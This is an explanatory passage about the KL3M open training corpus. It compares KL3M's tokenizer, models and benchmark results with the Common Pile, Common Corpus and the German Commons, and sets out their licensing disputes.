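All of these counts depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. KL3M's tokenizer uses a common method called byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters, merges the pair that most often occurs side by side into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is large enough.

A tokenizer built from legal and financial text has legal and financial words in its vocabulary. Bommarito, Katz and Bommarito (2025) show in *KL3M Tokenizers* that their tokenizer represents "certiorari" (a higher court's order to review a case) as one token, while the tokenizer for OpenAI's GPT-4o uses three. They also added some tokens by hand, including the years from 1776 to 2050, Roman numerals and common legal citations.

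The KL3M Data Project compares the main KL3M tokenizer with others on five kinds of text. The table gives the number of tokens per 1,000 characters, so lower is better.

| Text | KL3M | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Code | 318 | 372 | 372 | 360 |
| Court documents | 274 | 297 | 299 | 352 |
| Congressional hearings | 229 | 248 | 248 | 377 |
| SEC filings | 182 | 198 | 199 | 372 |
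| General text | 206 | 203 | 207 | 212 |
| Average | 242 | 264 | 265 | 334 |

The KL3M Data Project describes this as a 9% improvement over GPT-4o on average and 17% on the US Code. Those percentages are the extra tokens that GPT-4o needs, which means KL3M uses about 8% fewer tokens on average and 14% fewer on the US Code. KL3M has no advantage over GPT-4o on general text. Each test set had only 20 to 100 documents, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

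The same paper wrongly identifies GPT-4o's tokenizer as cl100k_base, an older OpenAI tokenizer with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists vocabularies of 199,998 tokens for GPT-4o and 100,256 for GPT-3.5. The mistake is probably only in the name, because the KL3M paper also describes its tokenizer's vocabulary of about 131,000 as 35% smaller than GPT-4o's, which is correct only if GPT-4o's has about 200,000.

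A more efficient tokenizer splits the same text into fewer tokens, so two projects can report very different token counts for the same corpus. At the rates in the table, EDGAR's 975 billion tokens would become about 1.06 trillion with GPT-4o's tokenizer and about 2 trillion with GPT-2's. The gap with GPT-2 is probably so wide because company filings contain many tables padded with spaces, and KL3M's tokenizer has special tokens for runs of spaces.

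The KL3M team built separate tokenizers for correcting OCR errors, with vocabularies of about 4,000 to 16,000 short tokens. An ordinary tokenizer may split a misspelt word quite differently from the correct one. Short tokens make the two sequences of tokens more similar, so a model can learn to replace "5enate" with "Senate".

### Access and later releases

The complete collection is in an Amazon S3 storage bucket. Whoever downloads the data pays for the transfer, because Bommarito and colleagues' non-profit could not afford to. Transfers within the same Amazon region are free, and the authors offer to help other users find an alternative. The tokenised datasets are on Hugging Face and the code is on GitHub. An auditor will probably need the S3 bucket, since the tokenised records do not include the hash or the licence note.

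The data is released under a CC BY licence and the code under the permissive MIT licence. The CC BY licence can cover only what the institute added, because copying a public-domain text does not give anyone the right to put conditions on it.

The release also includes examples for later stages of training, when developers teach a model to perform particular tasks. These include questions and answers from agency websites and federal regulations, summaries, exercises in drafting patents and contracts, classification tasks, and conversations from public hearings. Many of the examples reuse material already in the documents. For instance, an agency's own abstract of a rule can serve as the example summary. For people who build extraction software, the release includes more than 400,000 original PDF, Word, Excel and PowerPoint files from government websites.

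The authors call the collection a "living" dataset and intend to keep adding to it. By October 2025 the code repository, ALEA Institute's *KL3M Training Data*, listed Germany's federal law gazette, a source that the April paper does not mention, and had empty headings for Australia, Canada and India. The repository still directed users to the S3 bucket and to a Hugging Face snapshot dated 24 March 2025. The snapshot is better for repeating an experiment because the contents of the bucket can change.

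ALEA Institute's *kl3m-005-multi-word-example-32k tokenizer* introduced tokens that can cover several words at once, which makes token counts even harder to compare. By December 2025, the ALEA Institute page on Hugging Face offered a family of multi-word tokenizers, along with new models of 170 million and 500 million parameters. The larger model was trained on a newer sample of the data, kl3m-data-sample-006-medium, according to its model card, ALEA Institute's *KL3M 500M, 7th Gen Model, Step 37000 (4x Stacked Architecture)*.

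## How the data performs and how it compares with other open datasets

Bommarito and colleagues don't describe a training run in their data paper, so it contains no direct evidence of how well a model learns from the 2025 corpus. They point instead to small models that 273 Ventures trained in 2023 and 2024 on a US-only part of the older Kelvin Legal DataPack.

### The KL3M models

273 Ventures trained the smallest model, with 170 million parameters, on twelve consumer graphics cards, and it can run on a MacBook Air. The company trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on eight data-centre chips and the 3.7-billion-parameter model on 32. It designed the models for legal, regulatory and financial work, such as answering basic questions about regulations, drafting contract clauses and extracting structured data from documents. For example, given the heading "Governing Law", the smallest model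 might write a sentence choosing Delaware law.

None of these models is a finished assistant. They are small and were trained on little text about following instructions, so ALEA Institute's *kl3m-003-1.7b Model* page recommends them mainly for fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) or for helping to train larger models.

The institute evaluates the models by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about each next token. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if choosing between two equally likely tokens. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scores 2.00 on legal text, 9.61 on news articles and 18.25 on a test set labelled "Wiki". ALEA Institute's *kl3m-170m Model* page lists 2.31, 11.20 and 19.58 for a model a tenth of the size. The low legal scores may partly reflect the stock phrases that legal documents repeat, and the institute does not describe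 its legal test set.

It also says that the models beat many larger ones on legal text, but gives no scores for them. Perplexity also depends on the tokenizer, which makes it hard to compare model families. The ALEA Institute lists identical scores for the 3.7-billion-parameter and 1.7-billion-parameter models, so someone probably copied them from one page to the other.

### The Common Pile experiment

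The best evidence about the 2025 corpus comes from a rival project. In June 2025, Kandpal and colleagues trained otherwise identical models on the Common Pile and several other datasets. Each model had 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 28 billion tokens, counted with the GPT-2 tokenizer. The researchers then gave the models multiple-choice tests without worked examples ("zero-shot").

The tests cover school science (ARC and OpenBookQA), academic and professional subjects (MMLU), everyday situations (HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA), physical common sense (PIQA) and social situations (SocialIQA). "Comma" is the filtered and rebalanced version of the Common Pile. The Pile, OSCAR and FineWeb contain unlicensed text, and the last two come from the web. The first column of scores shows roughly what a model would get by guessing.

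| Test | Guessing | KL3M | Open License Corpus | Common Corpus | The Pile | Comma | OSCAR | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 25 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 34.2 | 37.0 | 38.0 | 35.4 | 38.0 |
| MMLU | 25 | 26.3 | 27.5 | 27.0 | 27.8 | 29.5 | 27.6 | 29.1 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 29.9 | 33.8 | 33.6 | 35.8 | 39.9 | 40.8 | 48.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 28.4 | 27.4 | 30.2 | 28.6 | 32.4 | 30.4 | 34.2 |
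| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 26.8 | 27.7 | 26.4 | 31.5 | 29.6 | 32.1 | 33.6 |
| PIQA | 50 | 58.2 | 59.4 | 61.0 | 66.8 | 65.8 | 69.7 | 73.4 |
| SocialIQA | 33 | 38.0 | 38.5 | 37.7 | 38.2 | 39.4 | 39.7 | 40.3 |
| Average as printed | – | 36.2 | 37.3 | 37.6 | 39.6 | 40.8 | 40.9 | 43.7 |

The printed averages are higher than the plain means of the seven tests, which are 34.2 for KL3M, 39.2 for Comma and 42.4 for FineWeb. An eighth score of about 50 to 53 for each model would explain the difference. That score may come from Winogrande, a two-choice test that Kandpal and colleagues decided to leave out. The ranking is the same either way.

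KL3M comes last on average, but the gap with the Open License Corpus is only about one point, and the table has no margins of error. KL3M also beats that corpus on OpenBookQA, and beats Common Corpus on CommonsenseQA and SocialIQA. The gap with FineWeb is much harder to dismiss. More than half of it comes from HellaSwag and PIQA, which test everyday knowledge that people write about on the web. Kandpal and colleagues cite research showing that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on text from personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sports. A corpus of company filings and court records has very little text like that. MMLU is less informative, because even the best model beat guessing by less than five points.

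Two features of the experiment probably put KL3M at a disadvantage. The Common Pile team decided how much of each source to include by training a separate model on each of its larger sources and scoring those models on the same set of tests. They also filtered the text and removed duplicates. They describe no similar preparation for KL3M, so its score is closer to that of a raw collection, while Comma's is that of a mixture chosen with these tests in mind. The team also checked whether Comma's lead came from its question-and-answer datasets, and removing them lowered its printed average only to 40.0.

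The other disadvantage is the GPT-2 tokenizer, which encodes company filings inefficiently. At the rates in the KL3M team's tokenizer tests, 28 billion GPT-2 tokens would hold about 43% less text from SEC filings than from general writing. The KL3M model may therefore have been trained on much less text than the others.

Still, the experiment gives a good reason not to train a general-purpose model on KL3M alone. Bommarito and colleagues present the corpus as a foundation for small or specialised models, and as data to combine with licensed text. The experiment is much weaker evidence about those uses, because Kandpal and colleagues did not test the models on contracts, statutes, financial reports or long documents, and did not mix KL3M with other data. Bommarito and colleagues had begun to build tests of statutory interpretation, case analysis and contract review, but their paper reports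 no results from them.

### Evidence from patents and government documents

The Common Pile also contains patents and documents from the US Government Publishing Office, which KL3M draws on too. After testing its sources separately, the Common Pile team used only a quarter of the text from each of these two. Patents fell from 36% of the filtered text to about 4% of the tokens in the training mixture, partly because the team repeated many other sources six times. Court decisions from the Caselaw Access Project did better in the tests, and the team used all of them once. It repeated Regulations.gov text six times, but only because it assumed that its smaller sources were good.

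Patents and GovInfo make up about an eighth of KL3M's tokens. The Common Pile has no EDGAR data, so these weights are not direct evidence about the company filings that dominate KL3M.

A less prominent experiment in the same paper is more encouraging. Kandpal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in three stages. Patents made up two thirds of the first stage, and old books most of the rest. The second stage used the normal mixture, and the third used a selection of the best sources. The model averaged 53.5 on a broader set of tests, against 53.8 for a similar model trained on the normal mixture throughout. So a large amount of formal text seems to do little harm if more varied material follows, which is roughly how Bommarito and colleagues expect people to use KL3M.

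### What leaving out share-alike text costs

The Common Pile team trained its main models on a more varied open collection. The 7-billion-parameter model, trained on a trillion tokens, averaged 54.7, slightly above Meta's original Llama model of the same size (53.4). Both were far behind Qwen3 8B, which scored 71.3 after training on 36 trillion tokens.

Other open collections share some of KL3M's weakness in everyday knowledge. In *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on their multilingual dataset. It scored 0.797 on a grammar test, close to the 0.799 of Google's Gemma 3 1B. But it scored only 0.526 on choosing the right ending for a short story, where guessing gives 0.5 and Gemma scored 0.594.

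The table below compares KL3M with the Common Pile, Common Corpus and a German collection built partly from Common Corpus and described in *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025).

| | KL3M | Common Pile | Common Corpus | German Commons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.35 trillion tokens (KL3M tokenizer) | 7.6 terabytes of text; 1.8 after filtering | 2.0 trillion tokens (PleIAs tokenizer) | 155 billion tokens (GPT-2 tokenizer) |
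| Languages | Mostly English, some other EU languages | Mainly English | 48% English, 14% French, 6% German, many others | German |
| Kinds of text | Company filings, court records, laws, patents, government publications | Code, patents, research papers, wikis, forums, books, video transcripts | Old books and newspapers, government text, research papers, code, wikis | Mostly old newspapers and books |
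| CC BY-SA text | Excluded | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Licence records | A licence field for each original document | Licence information included with the data | A licence field, filled in for "the vast majority" of the corpus | A standard licence code for each document |

Langlais and colleagues and Gienapp and colleagues both describe KL3M as an English collection, but this overlooks the text from the EU's Official Journal.

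The main disagreement is over share-alike licences, which the KL3M authors reject as a burden on developers. Kandpal and colleagues respond that KL3M "almost exclusively consists of government documents" as a result. (Company filings are actually the largest part, although companies write them for a government agency.)

This is a real drawback, because a small amount of share-alike text can be very useful. Wikimedia projects and Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites make up only 8% of the Common Pile's filtered text, but its team valued them enough to repeat them six times, so they supplied 22% of the training tokens.

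But the share-alike rule only partly explains why KL3M is so narrow. In Common Corpus, text labelled CC BY-SA makes up less than 4% of the tokens, while text labelled public domain makes up 57%. Much of the public domain text is old books and newspapers, and any whose copyright has expired would pass the KL3M tests. Bommarito and colleagues could have included a large collection of these without accepting any share-alike licences. Doing so might not have raised their scores much, since the Common Pile team also gave a low weight to some of its old books.

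KL3M also takes CC BY text only where giving credit is practical. The largest part of the Comma mixture, at 27% of tokens, is a set of research papers, almost all under CC BY. Giving credit for six million papers would be much harder than crediting the EU.

A developer who accepts the legal risk can download Wikipedia and add it to KL3M. Removing share-alike text from a mixed collection is harder, because it works only if the licence labels are reliable.

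### Which dataset is the largest

All four projects describe themselves as the largest of some kind:

- Bommarito and colleagues claim the largest comprehensive "training data pipeline" that minimises copyright and contract risk. That covers the software and original files as well as the text.
- Kandpal and colleagues claim the largest collection of openly licensed text, and count it in bytes.
- Langlais and colleagues claim the largest open dataset for pretraining, and count it in tokens across all languages.
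- Gienapp and colleagues claim only the largest openly licensed collection in German, which does not conflict with the others.

The Common Pile contains 7.6 terabytes of raw text, slightly more than Common Corpus, which has 7.4. Kandpal and colleagues put KL3M at 3 terabytes. KL3M's own figure of 28 terabytes is not comparable because it measures compressed original files such as PDFs.

About 63% of the Common Pile's raw bytes are computer code, and filtering removes most of that code. At the Common Pile paper's ratio of four bytes per token, the raw collection would hold about 1.9 trillion tokens and the filtered version about 460 billion. This probably explains why Gienapp and colleagues give the Common Pile's size as about two trillion tokens, while Langlais and colleagues give one trillion, the size of the training mixture including repeats.

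Common Corpus is probably the largest of the four for ordinary writing. It has about 970 billion tokens in English alone, while the Common Pile has roughly 700 billion in total outside its main code dataset. KL3M's ready-to-use snapshot of 580 billion tokens is larger than the filtered Common Pile, but KL3M did worse in the experiment, so size is a poor guide for choosing a dataset. None of the four is large by the standards of commercial models. Langlais and colleagues note that recent models with public documentation had trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens.

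### The dispute over Common Corpus

Bommarito and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that Common Corpus had no substantive description of how its creators verified copyright, and that even a cursory look revealed "a significant quantity of copyrighted or restrictively licensed content". This is a serious charge, but they gave no examples and no estimate of the quantity.

The difference between KL3M and Common Corpus may be partly one of definitions. Common Corpus openly includes about 75 billion tokens of CC BY-SA text, which is restrictively licensed by KL3M's standards but not by those of most open-data projects. It also includes almost 10 billion tokens of annual reports from the SEC, which its makers call public domain. "The KL3M Data Project" treats such filings as copyrighted, but KL3M includes them too, so their presence in Common Corpus is hardly grounds for objection.

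Kandpal and colleagues write that Common Corpus does not keep full licence information for each document across all its sources, and that it relies on OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers known to contain inaccurate licence data. They worry about "licence laundering", where someone who does not own a work reposts it under an open licence. So they rejected both OpenAlex and YouTube Commons, a set of video transcripts that Common Corpus also uses, and instead chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand.

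The complaint about OpenAlex could affect a lot of text, since OpenAlex supplies 192 billion tokens, nearly a tenth of Common Corpus. Langlais and colleagues kept only papers that OpenAlex lists as CC BY, CC BY-SA or public domain, so the filter's accuracy depends on those listings being correct.

Their paper describes how they checked old books and newspapers, so the complaint in the KL3M paper about missing documentation is now out of date. Where they could not rely on a library's assurance, they included a work only if 70 years had passed since the death of a non-US author, or 95 years since publication for a US author. If they could not identify an author, they used a cut-off date of 1884.

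These rules are cautious, but the same paper describes a set of European newspapers that runs to 1990. A newspaper from 1990 would normally still be in copyright, so either a library had permission to release it, later filtering removed it, or it should not have been included. The paper does not report how many such recent issues remain.

Gienapp and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They applied stricter licence and quality criteria to the German part of Common Corpus, which cut it from 112 billion tokens to 70 billion. They do not separate the effects of the two sets of criteria, and some of the difference may come from using another tokenizer, so the 42 billion-token reduction does not measure the amount of infringing text. They also kept YouTube Commons, and acknowledge that they trusted the licences they were given without auditing them.

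In their discussion of KL3M, Langlais and colleagues credit it with "strictly permissive licensing" and do not respond to the accusation. On this evidence, Common Corpus has weaker licence checks than KL3M or the Common Pile, but the KL3M paper does not show that a significant share of Common Corpus is unlawful to use.

### Shared standards and reuse

The people behind these datasets had worked together shortly before on *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, a January 2025 paper that came out of a meeting hosted by the Mozilla Foundation and the research group EleutherAI. Its 39 authors included Jillian Bommarito of KL3M, Pierre-Carl Langlais of Common Corpus and Stella Biderman of the Common Pile.

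The recommendations that Langlais and colleagues describe include documenting a dataset well, recording the preferences of the people whose work it contains, checking quality as well as licences, and leaving out highly sensitive data. KL3M is well documented but does poorly at leaving out sensitive data. By contrast, the Common Pile team replaces email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with markers in many of its sources, and the Common Corpus team replaces such details with realistic but invented ones.

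Other dataset builders have used KL3M mainly as a point of comparison. Gienapp and colleagues cite it as a project that excludes share-alike text, but they follow the Common Pile's definition of an open licence instead.

The ALEA Institute adapted the 170-million-parameter model to write patents. It also described an early project to generate and share "obvious inventions" as cheaply as possible, presumably to make them harder for others to patent.

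Public use of the original models appears modest. Hugging Face has shown 126 monthly downloads for the smallest model, 35 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 38 for the largest. These figures exclude downloads of the training data, which may well be the more useful part of the project.
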